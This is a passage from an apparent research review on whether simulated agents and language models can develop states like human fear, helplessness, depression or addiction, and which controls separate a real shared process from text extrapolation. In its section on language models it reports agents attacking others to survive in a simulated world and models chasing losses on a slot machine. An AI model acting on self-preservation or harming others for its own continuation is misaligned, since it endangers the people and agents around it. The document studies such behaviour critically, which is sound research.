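The second part resembles a check that neuropsychologists make on memory tests. A low score may mean that the patient has a poor memory, wasn't trying, or was pretending to forget. One such check asks 50 questions with two possible answers each. Somebody who remembers nothing should get about 25 right by guessing, and has less than a 1 in 80,000 chance of scoring 10 or lower. A patient who scores 10 has almost certainly recognised the right answers and avoided them.

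With a language model, the main thing to rule out is extrapolation from text. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving at least two models from other developers the same text as the tested model, and having them predict how a person would respond and how a model would. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't distinguish a real state from a continuation of the text. When they tried this on a published study of GPT-4's answers to an anxiety questionnaire, the outside models predicted both the rise in its score after stories of trauma and the fall after relaxation exercises.

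Forecasts of a model's answers cannot establish whether it has the human process. A correct forecast does not rule it out, since a model with the process would give the same answers. A wrong forecast gives researchers a reason to look inside the model if the surprise appears again when they repeat the experiment. The forecasting models must come from other developers because a copy of the same model might predict the result correctly for the same hidden reason.

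An outsider's forecast can't serve as the control when training has changed the network itself, because there is no single text for the outsider to read. Researchers can instead use a "told copy", a copy of the model from before the training that reads the training examples or a description of the training but isn't trained. It is like Olsson and Phelps's volunteers who were told that a shock would follow the face but never felt one. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, reading about the training was enough to cause the change. A different result shows that the training did more than reading about it did, but only if researchers have first checked on another task that the copy can use such a description.

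If a model shows a human-like fault after training, rewards might have strengthened a character it had learned from fiction. Researchers can test this by telling a copy of the model to play the character, or by removing the part of the network associated with it. They can also give the same training to an agent that has never read anything, and so has learned no characters from fiction. Any network that performs badly after a "trauma" may simply be damaged, in which case it should also be worse at unrelated tasks.

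### The dogs that stopped trying

The third part requires two theories that disagree about something a researcher can test. The history of learned helplessness shows how long it can take to find such a test. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability* that the discovery was an accident. Two older students in their laboratory had given dogs 64 shocks, each paired with a tone. The students later put these dogs in a box where they could escape a shock just by jumping a low hurdle. Most of them never learned to do so, though dogs that had not been through the first stage learned easily.

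Seligman and Maier wanted to know whether the shocks or the lack of control had caused this. In 1967 they gave one group of dogs shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog from the first and received the same shocks at the same times, but could not stop them. A third group got no shocks. Only the second group later failed to escape.

They concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. An animal's control over relief can be written as

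$$\text{control} = P(\text{relief} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{relief} \mid \text{no act})$$

Suppose a shock ends within five seconds 60 percent of the time when a dog presses the panel, and 60 percent of the time when it doesn't. The dog might conclude that pressing works fairly well if it noticed only the first figure. By comparing the two, it would realise that it had no control. On this theory, it would then expect no control in the next situation either, so it would stop trying.

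But another theory explains the same results. Passivity might be the normal reaction to long, painful shocks, and the dogs in the first group might have stayed active because they learned that they *did* have control. Baratta and colleagues say that they did not consider this at the time, and their later experiments could not have shown which theory was right. For example, dogs that first had shocks they could stop were protected against the effects of later shocks they couldn't stop. Under the first theory, the early experience made it harder for them to learn that they were helpless, while under the second, what they had learned about control continued to suppress their passivity.

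In 2005 Amat and colleagues ran an experiment for which the theories predicted different results. They gave rats tail shocks, which some rats could stop by turning a wheel, and temporarily silenced part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in some of them. Rats with this region silenced learned to turn the wheel as fast as the others. If helplessness came from learning that nothing works, they should have been fine afterwards, since turning the wheel had worked. If control protects a rat through this region, they should have become passive. The next day, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

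Other experiments make it less likely that the silenced rats turned the wheel without noticing that it gave them control, and so still learned that they were helpless, as a defender of the original theory could argue. Silencing the region made no difference to rats without control, although one might expect it to disrupt their learning too if they needed to work out that their actions had no effect. Researchers also produced the same later behaviour in rats that had been given no shock to learn from, by using drugs to activate a group of serotonin neurons deep in the brain.

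Baratta and colleagues now think that shock excites these neurons whether or not a rat can stop it, and that the prefrontal region inhibits them when it detects that the rat has control. This also explains why the effect wears off after two or three days, which is about how long the neurons stay oversensitive but a surprisingly short time for an animal to remember that it was helpless.

Resemblance would not have revealed any of this, and it can mislead even when comparing one rat with another. Female rats learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but having control does not protect them. They seem to learn it as a habit, using a different part of the brain. The apparent signs of depression also do not always occur together. After the shocks, rats lose some of their liking for sugar whether or not they had control.

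Researchers have also found helplessness in species very unlike us. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* lists studies of it in mice, rats, fish and people. In *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, flies that could not control their shocks walked more slowly and took longer to escape towards light, but the researchers could not prove that lack of control caused every change. If a machine stopped trying after repeated failure, it would take at least as much investigation to show that it shared this fault.

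### The same test on a machine

A helplessness experiment on a machine could use two identical copies that take the same actions and receive the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards would depend on its actions. This follows the paired-dog design and is stricter than a comparison with an untrained copy, which would show that the history mattered but not that control did. The equivalent of Amat's experiment would be to find the part of the network that registers control, switch it off in the copy that has control, and see whether that copy later becomes passive.

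Schulz and Scheuber work out a similar test for compulsion. In one experiment, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for a reward after the experimenters told them the reward was now worthless, much like the well-trained rats that kept pressing a lever for food that disgusted them. One theory is that the patients' habits are too strong. Another is that they are poor at planning around outcomes. Consistent with this, they knew less than healthy volunteers about which response earned which reward. Researchers have also tried five times to create such habits in healthy people through very long training and failed each time, which favours the second theory.

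To test whether strong habits or poor planning make a machine keep pursuing a reward that has lost its value, researchers could train one copy briefly and another for a long time, and then make the reward worthless. If habits are the cause, only the second copy should keep pursuing it. That copy should still know which action earned which reward, and it should stop once the researchers switch off the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. If poor planning is the cause, both copies should continue, both should have a weak knowledge of the outcomes, and switching off the pathway shouldn't help. For a language model, switching off the pathway is the most informative step, because the text it reads stays the same, so extrapolation from that text can't explain a change in behavior. However, today's networks seldom have parts that separate so neatly.

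Response to treatment is a weaker test of a shared fault in a machine than it was in amphetamine psychosis. A machine can't take the drug. It can be given a relaxation exercise as text, but a language model could predict the effect of that exercise from its training data.

### Forty-three studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their standard to 43 published studies that described a machine in psychiatric terms or produced a comparable state in one.

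| What the study had to establish | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's history changed it | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Nothing but a shared process explains the change* | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| The change fits one human theory and not its rivals | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

*One further study had no alternative explanation to exclude.

Most of the studies included an identical copy, but many recorded only a questionnaire score or some other output. In 13 studies the data supported an alternative explanation, and in 12 of these a description, an instruction or a change of wording was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. No study of a machine trained on text ruled out extrapolation, since none used a forecast or a told copy. Three studies compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, and all three were inconclusive.

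Seven of the studies did not try to produce a state. Of the other 36, Schulz and Scheuber class 27 as untested, meaning that a forecast or a told copy could still settle the question either way. The remaining nine produced real changes that extrapolation cannot explain and that nobody has yet matched to a theory of a human process. Six of these came from trial-and-error learners, and three came from language models that received the same text in every condition, so the text could not account for the difference.

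These totals are good evidence of how rarely researchers have run the right controls, but weaker evidence about machines, particularly trial-and-error learners, which were the subject of only seven studies in the audit. People who work on such learners seldom use psychiatric terms, so the search probably missed many relevant experiments. Schulz and Scheuber had one language model rate the studies and a second check the ratings. Their classifications matched for 41 of the 43 studies, but no human checked them.

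### What the standard cannot decide

If a machine passed all three tests, that would show that a certain computation is enough to produce the fault. Only research on people can establish whether their brains perform that computation. The tests also might not show that the machine had been through the same thing as a rat given shocks it can't stop. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that the comparison treats failures an agent can't prevent as equivalent to those shocks, and that none of their tests checks this assumption.

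The standard may also reject some machines that do share a human process. If a language model had something that worked exactly like human fear, it would respond as frightened people do, and the outside models would predict its behaviour from textbooks. The better psychologists had described the fear, the harder it would be to detect from behaviour, so researchers would have to rely on changing the model's internal workings. Schulz and Scheuber chose to risk missing true matches because accepting a false one would mislead research on patients, but an engineer worried about a panicking AI might prefer to risk accepting false matches.

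Their criteria also do not cover whether a change makes the machine worse off. An agent could share the mechanism of human caution and benefit from it, as Nesse's animal benefits from running from most noises.

The standard also cannot detect feelings, because it compares what machines and people compute. A simple learner with no knowledge of language might pass all three tests for helplessness if it tracked whether its actions had any effect and became passive under the right conditions. Passing would not show that the learner was conscious, which Ashrafian would have to establish before calling it ill.

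## Experiments on simulated agents that never read human text

An agent that learns by trial and error, like a laboratory rat, cannot have picked up human faults from books. If it develops something like a human fear or addiction, the likeness must come from how it learns, from the world it lives in, or from something the experimenter did to it. Schulz and Scheuber think these agents have so far produced the machine states closest in design to animal models of mental disorder.

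An experimenter can create a fault in an agent by changing its rewards or network until it misbehaves. This shows that a machine can have the fault, but not that it would develop the fault in an ordinary simulated upbringing. There is much better evidence for that when the fault emerges in an ordinary learner whose designers did nothing to cause it. Many experiments fall in between, because a deliberately created fault may have unplanned effects.

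### One added term for each disorder

Prasad put in seven faults. The agents lived in small grid worlds, saw a patch of seven squares by seven, and could turn left, turn right or step forward. For each fault, Prasad changed one thing about how the agent's rewards worked. For anxiety, the reward at each step became

$$r' = r - w\,\frac{k}{n}$$

where *r* is the ordinary reward, *n* is the number of threats in the world, *k* is how many of them the agent can see, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. The agent had a choice of two goals at equal distances. One was at the end of a corridor lined with lava, and the other was in the open but worth only 0.15 times as much.

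If the risky goal is worth 1, an agent that chooses the safe one gives up 0.85. At the strongest setting, *w* was 0.3, so six steps with half the lava in view would subtract 0.9, making the safe goal the better choice. Ordinary agents chose the risky goal 73 percent of the time, while the most heavily penalised agents never did. Prasad accepts that this is unsurprising, since an agent that loses points near threats will avoid them.

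| Fault | Added term | Measure | Ordinary agent | Strongest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty for threats in view | Choice of the risky goal | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Mania | Penalty for threats out of view | Death rate | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Compulsive checking | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Depression | Cost for each step forward | Share of actions that are steps forward | 0.81 | 0.00 |
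| Impulsivity | Heavier discounting of later rewards | Choice of a nearer, smaller reward | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Addiction | Bonus for standing on a "drug" square | Share of time on that square | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Trauma | Shock on a square on the short route | Distance from that square | 2.20 | 5.76 |

Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed (2024), in *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, had produced anxious and compulsive behaviour with similar methods, but they chose the labels after watching the agents. In the new study, Prasad chose one measure for each fault in advance and trained ten agents at each dose, or thirty for anxiety, for a total of 1,375 training runs.

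Four kinds of control agent had no added term for a disorder. One was an ordinary learner, one received random numbers as an extra input, one earned a bonus for novelty, and one received the same information about threats as the anxious agents but no penalty. None of them developed the disorders, although the agents rewarded for novelty often died in the lava. The controls chose the risky goal between 53 and 100 percent of the time. Agents with the weakest anxiety penalty chose it 43 percent of the time, too close to the controls' range to show a clear effect, but agents with the next stronger penalty chose it 20 percent of the time.

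Prasad also tested whether any penalty of the same size would have made the agents avoid the corridor. In one version, the agents lost as many points as before, but at times unrelated to the threats they could see. Avoidance almost disappeared, so the agents were responding to the threats and not merely to losing points.

Compulsive checking was harder to produce, and Prasad's first two designs failed. The first penalised agents for being uncertain about what to do, which Prasad expected to make them check more. They checked less, because the penalty rewarded decisiveness. The second gave agents a fixed bonus for returning to a checkpoint. They ignored a small bonus, and with a large one they did nothing but return to the checkpoint. Checking increased gradually with the size of the starting bonus only when each return earned half as much as the one before. With a starting bonus of 0.6, for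 example, all the returns in an episode could total at most 1.2. Prasad based this version on a psychological theory in which each check reassures a patient less than the last.

Two of the faults carried over to a three-dimensional world, where agents saw only an image of what was in front of them. Agents penalized for moving stopped moving, and agents given a drug bonus stayed near the drug. The anxiety penalty had no effect because ordinary agents already avoided the threat completely. The results of this test are less reliable than the others because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures on whether the addicted agents also moved less.

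### When the cause goes away

Prasad then took the five worst-affected agents for each fault, removed the added term and continued training them. Addiction, mania and checking disappeared. Agents that lost the drug bonus spent no time on the drug square, while those that kept it still spent 68 percent of their time there.

Anxiety and trauma mostly persisted, although nobody had written this persistence into the rewards. On average, the formerly anxious agents chose the risky goal 20 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 39 percentage points. These figures would result if one of the five agents had recovered completely and the other four not at all.

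The difference probably depends on what reward the agent still receives. Without the bonus, the drug square gives no reward, so an addicted agent has to look elsewhere. An anxious agent still collects the small, safe reward and never learns that the corridor no longer carries a penalty. Early bad luck can keep a learner away from a good place for the same reason, and here the problem appeared in a neural network with no special mechanism for trauma.

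The treatment results were consistent with this trap. Prasad first offered a reward for reaching the feared goal, which failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Prasad then penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. Back in the original world, the anxious agents chose the risky goal 93 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the traumatised ones took the short route. This second treatment resembles exposure therapy in which patients also give up their usual means of avoidance.

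The agents resemble patients only up to a point. Impulsive agents also failed to recover when Prasad restored their patience. They kept taking the nearer reward, worth 0.5, and never went back to the one worth 1, which fear cannot explain. A simpler explanation for all three cases is that a learner stops looking for better rewards once it has an adequate one. The addicted agents lost interest as soon as the bonus stopped, whereas people often crave a drug long after they stop taking it.

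Mania alone killed up to 82 percent of agents, but adding impulsivity had the unplanned effect of reducing the death rate to zero. Prasad explains that an agent needs several committed steps to reach the lava, and a short-sighted agent won't take them. Prasad predicts that impulsivity should likewise make mania less deadly in people. But the mania penalty applies at every step, so death may also have been attractive because it ended the penalty, and a short-sighted agent would care less about avoiding future penalties. If this explains the result, we can learn little about patients from it. Prasad has not compared any of the seven faults with data from humans or animals.

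### Weakening the network

Experimenters can also damage an agent's network without changing its rewards. In *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that depression results from a loss of connections between brain cells. They made every connection in an agent's network continually shrink in proportion to its strength, so stronger connections lost more.

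The agent's room contained one main goal, several small optional rewards and a hazard. Chalmers and colleagues compare the main goal to going to work, and the optional rewards to hobbies or time with friends. The damaged agents still reached the main goal every time, but collected only about one optional reward per episode, compared with almost two for healthy agents. When one extra turn would have earned a bonus, the damaged agents slightly preferred to skip it.

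The damaged agents showed three other signs of depression. They valued distant rewards less than healthy agents did, even though both had the same discount factor. They became averse to moving forward well before the hazard, at points where healthy agents still preferred to advance. They also explored more, as depressed people tend to do.

This experiment goes further than one that programs in a penalty for each symptom, because a single kind of damage produced four signs that nobody had programmed separately. Chalmers and colleagues also tested four rival explanations of depression: a weaker learning signal, heavier discounting of future rewards, faster learning from bad experiences, and more random exploration. None produced more than two of the four signs.

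Chalmers and colleagues suggest that a network with weaker connections can store less, so it keeps what it needs for the main goal and loses the rest. In support of this, the damaged agents also did slightly better than the healthy ones when the researchers removed the hazard and the optional rewards. When the researchers stopped the damage in the original room, the agents' rewards fell further, then slowly recovered as the agents relearned the room. The researchers infer that patients' experiences just after a treatment that restores connections may matter a great deal.

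The researchers may not have found the mechanism of depression. Schulz and Scheuber object that the researchers counted symptoms afterwards without first working out what each theory predicted. Deleting connections at random, another reasonable way to simulate the loss, did not produce the same range of signs. Others have used related kinds of damage to model Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism, so the method may not be specific to depression.

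These agents became depressed because Chalmers and colleagues shrank the connections in their networks too much, not because of anything that happened in their world. The experiment supports the view that a mind can break down in a human-looking way if its network fails in a particular way, but not the view that a hard life would have the same effect. An engineer could still cause this fault by accident, because shrinking connections a little is a standard way to improve learning, and it helped these agents too.

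### Punishing worlds

In other experiments, the cause lies in the agent's surroundings. In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) built a 20-by-20 grid with a goal worth 10 points. Every action in a five-by-five zone in the middle lost the agent points. Ordinary learners almost never reached the goal in ten runs, and once they entered the zone they stayed there for nearly the whole episode. Learners with a curiosity bonus did no better. Shahid's explanation is that the zone soon became predictable, so there was nothing left to be curious about.

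Shahid compares this to learned helplessness. It is a real failure, because staying in the zone costs more than leaving. By the written description, each action there loses 0.1 points, so crossing all five squares would cost about half a point on the way to a reward of 10. (A diagram in the paper gives the penalty as 2 points, which would make crossing far less attractive but staying even worse.)

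The comparison with helpless dogs is weak, though. The dogs had received shocks that they could not stop, whereas these agents could walk out of the zone at any time. The agents also didn't become passive; they could only move up, down, left or right, and a typical stuck agent went round in a loop. Most importantly, as Schulz and Scheuber point out, Shahid compared them with agents of other designs, not with identical agents trained without the zone, so we don't know whether the punishment caused the failure. The ordinary learner might have been bad at finding a distant goal anyway.

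Shahid then gave some agents an extra network that estimated how badly things were going. When the estimate passed a threshold inside the zone, the agent made a move from a special list meant to restore its sense of control. These agents usually escaped and reached the goal. But the list contained the same four moves as before, and the agent picked at random, so a few extra random steps might have been enough to free it without any sense of control.

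Unlike Shahid's experiment, Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses the paired design of the dog experiments, but its subject is a small language model. In all sixteen pairs, the copy of the model whose rewards depended on its actions later learned a new task faster. The other copy, which had no control over its rewards, learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so lacking control did little harm. An agent that has never read anything would be a better subject for this design.

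In *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors*, Hu (2026) varied only how dangerous the world was. The agents met threats, prey and possible allies, and had to protect both their physical condition and their social standing. Some kept their standing through dominance and others by being useful. Threat strength was 20 to 40 out of 100 in the mild world, 40 to 60 in the moderate one and 80 to 100 in the harsh one. Helplessness made up 15.2 percent of the dominant agents' behaviour in the harsh world, but they never acted helpless in the other two, and the useful agents never did in any of the three.

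Hu built helplessness into the list of possible actions, as a refusal to do anything when every option looks too bad. Agents could therefore choose how often to be helpless, but they did not invent helplessness. Refusing to act may also be sensible when the threats are much stronger than the agent. Hu presents the harsh world as a model of a bad childhood, but the agents never moved to a better world, so the experiment can't show whether their early life had lasting effects.

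Another 1,000 runs in the harsh world produced something closer to an emergent fault. The dominant agents fell into two groups, with helplessness averaging 0.43 percent of behaviour in 296 runs and 20 percent in the other 704. All these agents had the same design and faced the same range of dangers, so the difference must come from chance, either in their starting networks or in what happened to them. People who go through similar hardship also differ greatly in how well they cope, but the split is not enough to show that the causes are alike.

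### Learners with nothing added

Prasad found an emergent fault while still adjusting the learner. In a world with moving obstacles, an agent with common default settings spun in place until its time ran out. It had no penalty for seeing threats, and nobody had tried to make it anxious. To fix this, Prasad made it learn four times as fast and tripled its incentive to vary its actions, but the ordinary agents in the final results still succeeded only 30 percent of the time in that world.

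Prasad describes the agent as stuck in a poor solution that small changes would not improve, and the remedy fits that description, though an observer might think the agent had frozen in fear. The behavior seems to be a fault of the learning method, like the lasting damage from early training that Nikishin and colleagues found. It is good evidence that simulated learners can malfunction on their own, but it only weakly suggests that they malfunction as people do.

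Ordinary learners can also fail to develop a fear one would expect. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) let eight thirsty mice look for water in an arena where a robot chased them and hit them with puffs of air. The researchers then trained an agent in a simulated copy of the arena, where it gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one point for a puff. The mice succeeded 86 percent of the time and the agent about 80 percent, but they behaved very differently.

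About 70 percent of the mice's paths kept close to the walls, a common sign of anxiety in rodents, but none of the agent's did. The mice paused near the entrance in 27.7 percent of runs, while the agent never paused and went almost straight for the goal. A single puff made a mouse avoid the robot from then on, but the agent needed many.

Han and colleagues made the agent more cautious with two additions. First, they multiplied its bad experiences by 200 whenever it learned from them again, in imitation of trauma. Second, they lowered the value of situations in which the choice of action mattered a lot. The agent now learned to expect

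$$r + \gamma\,\big[Q - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)\big]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *γ* is the discount factor, *Q* is the value of the agent's chosen action in the next situation, and Var(*Q*) measures how much the values of all the possible actions there differ. The number *α* sets the strength of the penalty. If one action near the robot is worth 1 and another −1, the variance is 1, and the agent marks that situation down. If both actions are worth 0.5, the variance is zero and nothing changes.

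With both additions, the agent paused in 32.4 percent of runs. Its trips lasted 13.9 steps on average, compared with 14.0 for the mice and 7.1 for the ordinary agent. The agent still crossed the middle of the arena more than the mice did. Designers had to add the caution, because a simulated predator did not make an ordinary learner behave like an anxious animal.

One possible reason is that the penalty for being caught was too small to make caution worthwhile. Han and colleagues also point out that standard learners, unlike the ancestors of mice, never die permanently. Perhaps selection would produce the missing fear in a population whose members could.

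Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, ran a simulation of this kind. Prey ate food pellets and predators ate prey. As in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, agents inherited their reward functions but learned their behaviour from scratch. For prey, the reward at each step was

$$r = w_{\text{eat}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

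Here *n* is the number of pellets eaten and *m* is the effort of moving. The two *s* terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for out of range to 1 for touching. The *w* terms are inherited, and all of them started near zero. A prey animal with a *w*<sub>pred</sub> of −20 would lose one point for every step in which its predator reading was 0.5, and would learn to get away from predators.

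Kanagawa and Doya made a fear of predators possible by including a term for the sight of them, but did not set whether the term would be positive or negative. Over nearly 500 generations of prey, a dislike of seeing predators often evolved, and it was stronger when the predators had larger mouths and so caught prey more easily. This dislike is a drive in the full sense because it works on newborns that have never met a predator and don't know why predators are bad. Of these experiments, this one best supports the claim that selection in a simulated world produces drives like those of animals.

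Kanagawa and Doya's simulation also produced unfamiliar drives. In two of the five runs with standard predators, most prey evolved to like the sight of predators. They also evolved a strong liking for one another's company, and Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups protected them well enough to make individual fear unnecessary. Their ancestors had survived with the same liking for predators for hundreds of generations, though someone who watched a single animal approach a predator might call it self-destructive. In another run, the population split into a family line that stayed in groups and one that fled alone, and the solitary line eventually became larger.

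In a last experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pits. An agent that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a large loss given that prey in the main experiment usually needed to keep between 10 and 20 units to survive. This loss did not count in the agent's reward, so an inherited dislike of pits would have been useful, but none evolved. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that being hunted played an important part in the evolution of fear, and that harmful surroundings alone may not be enough to produce it.

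## Experiments on language models, which learn from human text first

Developers train language models on a large share of everything people have published, including writing about predators, famines, panic attacks and gambling debts. The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation had no such training. If a language model in a simulated world hoards food or sounds desperate after losing, it may have a state that works like the corresponding human one, or it may just be extrapolating from text. Both explanations usually predict the same behaviour.

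Rewards make it harder to tell where a model's wants come from. After the first stage of training, developers now train models by reward on long tasks in software environments, where a model might edit a program, run it and see whether it passes its tests. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the training most like an animal experiment, because what happens to the model depends on what it has done. A want could therefore come from text, from rewards, or from rewards that strengthened something the model had learned from text.

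### Hunger, attack and poison

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put language models into a world of 30 by 30 squares. Moving and waiting use a little energy, reproducing takes 150 units, and a square with food provides 50. The researchers warn each agent that it dies if its energy falls below zero, but they don't ask it to stay alive. They do ask it to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step, which invites emotional language.

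To study reproduction, Masumori and Ikegami switched off attacking and sharing and used only GPT-4o mini. With plenty of food, the agents reproduced without being asked, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced soon after they had enough energy, though some built up a reserve first. This is weak evidence of a drive to reproduce, since reproducing was one of the few actions available and a well-fed agent had little else to use its energy on. In a later run with attacking and sharing allowed, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents tried to reproduce often and shared little.

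The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps and warned that it would die soon if it stepped on the poison in between. Their reported percentages and margins fit six trials per model, so the table gives the number of trials out of six.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Obeyed despite the poison |
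|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

One agent said, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. If scarcity alone produced a survival instinct, we would expect the models to differ less.

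The "game" column shows trials with one added sentence, which told the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials with that sentence, compared with five of six without it. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a real instinct for survival, since GPT-4o became peaceful once nothing was at stake. I think the drop is at least as strong as evidence against such an instinct, because the energy rules were the same in both versions and a hungry animal stays hungry when somebody calls its situation a game. A difference this large would also arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

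The poison results have a simpler explanation than fear. Even the models that always obeyed averaged only 6.7 for northward progress, compared with 14 for most models on a safe route, which suggests that the poison usually killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had little reason to enter the poison. An agent that did expect to get across might also have stayed out for an instrumental reason, since it could not complete tasks if it died.

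Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human writing, which they describe as full of reasoning about survival, and they leave open whether the models formed goals or matched patterns. Their experiment shows that a model trained on text can bring self-preserving habits into a simulated world that never selected for them. Those habits varied a lot between models, all of which are now well over a year old.

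### A slot machine that loses money

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time. Each dollar staked loses ten cents on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1), so the best choice is not to play. Every bet was $10 in one version of the experiment, while in the other the model could choose any bet from $5 to $100.

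With fixed bets, between 0 and 3.1 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. With free bets, the range was 5 to 72 percent. Lee and colleagues also measured how much a model raised its stakes after losing, using the average of

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r_{t+1}-r_t}{r_t}\right)$$

over the rounds it lost and then bet again, where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the share of its money that it bet in round *t*. A model that bets $10 of its $100, loses, and bets $10 of the remaining $90 scores 0.11 without having raised its bet. Fixed betting produced a rise of about this size, 10 percent, after a single loss. Free betting produced a rise of 58 percent, so the models were chasing their losses to some extent.

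In a further experiment, Llama 3.1 went bankrupt far more often when it could change its stake every round. When the environment set the stake at $70, 2 percent of games ended in bankruptcy. When the model chose one stake at the start and had to keep it, 5 percent did. When it could choose again every round, with the same $70 limit, 85 percent did, although its average bet was only $31. In that condition it played about 16 rounds, so it staked roughly $490 in total and could expect to lose about half its money. Some of the extra bankruptcies therefore come from playing a losing game for longer. In other models, though, Lee and colleagues compared games with the same total amount staked, and free betting still led to more bankruptcies in all 24 comparisons, although each difference was small enough to be chance.

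The wording of the instructions strongly affected the results. Lee and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of five optional sentences. In four of the models, free betting led to bankruptcy in 11.5 percent of games with none of the sentences and 59 percent with all five. One sentence, included in half the combinations, told the model that the machine might have a hidden pattern. As Schulz and Scheuber object, this describes the belief the experiment was meant to detect, and reasoning that Lee and colleagues scored as an illusion of control was most common where the hint appeared. The hint doesn't explain most of the bankruptcies, since telling the model to set its own target or to maximise its reward increased them more.

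Lee and colleagues tried to rule out imitation by showing the models an example game in which a player either bet cautiously or kept raising the stakes. The example made a clear difference in only one of six comparisons, where bankruptcies rose from 21 to 52 percent. An arithmetic mistake in the example may have contributed to that rise. They conclude that imitation explains little, but the experiment only tests whether models copy an example they are shown. A model that had learned how gamblers behave from its training text could imitate them without being shown an example.

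They also told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. Under free betting, the bankruptcy rate then fell from 32 to 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15 to 0 percent for Gemma 2, but only from 82 to 47 percent for Llama 3.1. A compulsive gambler would probably not recover on hearing the odds, so Llama's behaviour looks closer to addiction than that of the other two models, which seem more misinformed than addicted.

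Some of the reasoning resembles that of the gamblers in Redish's account, who explain their losses away. After three losses in a row, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that they suggested "a potential cold streak". This could come from a general ability to sort events into different situations, as in Redish's model, or from training on what many gamblers have written about cold streaks.

In two models whose inner workings they could examine, Lee and colleagues compared the network's activity before bold bets with its activity before cautious ones. Adding the difference to the network made it bet more, and removing it made it bet less. The difference therefore helps to set the stake, but because it was built from bet sizes, it may represent only betting more, without any craving. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour. Every game also started afresh, so the experiment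 did not test whether a long losing run made the model more inclined to gamble the next time. Lasting beyond a single session is one of the main features of human addiction.

### Anxiety on a questionnaire

Questionnaires are even easier for a model to answer from text. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty questions from a standard anxiety test. It scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After it read a story about a trauma, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high range. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the score fell in between, and Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed the drop to the exercise.

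In 2026, Schulz and Scheuber applied their forecasting test to this experiment. They asked models from three other developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three responded that they were unfamiliar with the original study. They predicted the size and direction of both the rise and the fall in scores, though not the exact score after each text. We should therefore expect the published result whether GPT-4 had something like anxiety or was only continuing the text as a person would.

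Schulz and Scheuber then gave the questionnaire and texts to those three models and to GPT-4o, and the scores rose and fell in all four. Two results did not fit the forecasts. In the original experiment, GPT-4's score had also fallen after a neutral text, a vacuum-cleaner manual, but the new experiment did not reproduce this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation exercise than in any of the forecasts. Schulz and Scheuber don't regard this as evidence that Claude relaxed, but they think it would be a good starting point for studying what happens inside the model.

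Wekenborg and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, proposed testing psychological treatments on language models before patients. They used written scenarios to induce sadness, anxiety and other emotions in several models, which then rated the strength of each emotion. A mindfulness exercise lowered the ratings. But as Schulz and Scheuber point out, it also lowered them by more than half in models that had not read any of the scenarios and so had no induced emotion to relieve. Such a trial could still help predict how patients will respond, if someone later checks its predictions against patients.

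### Identical text, different treatment

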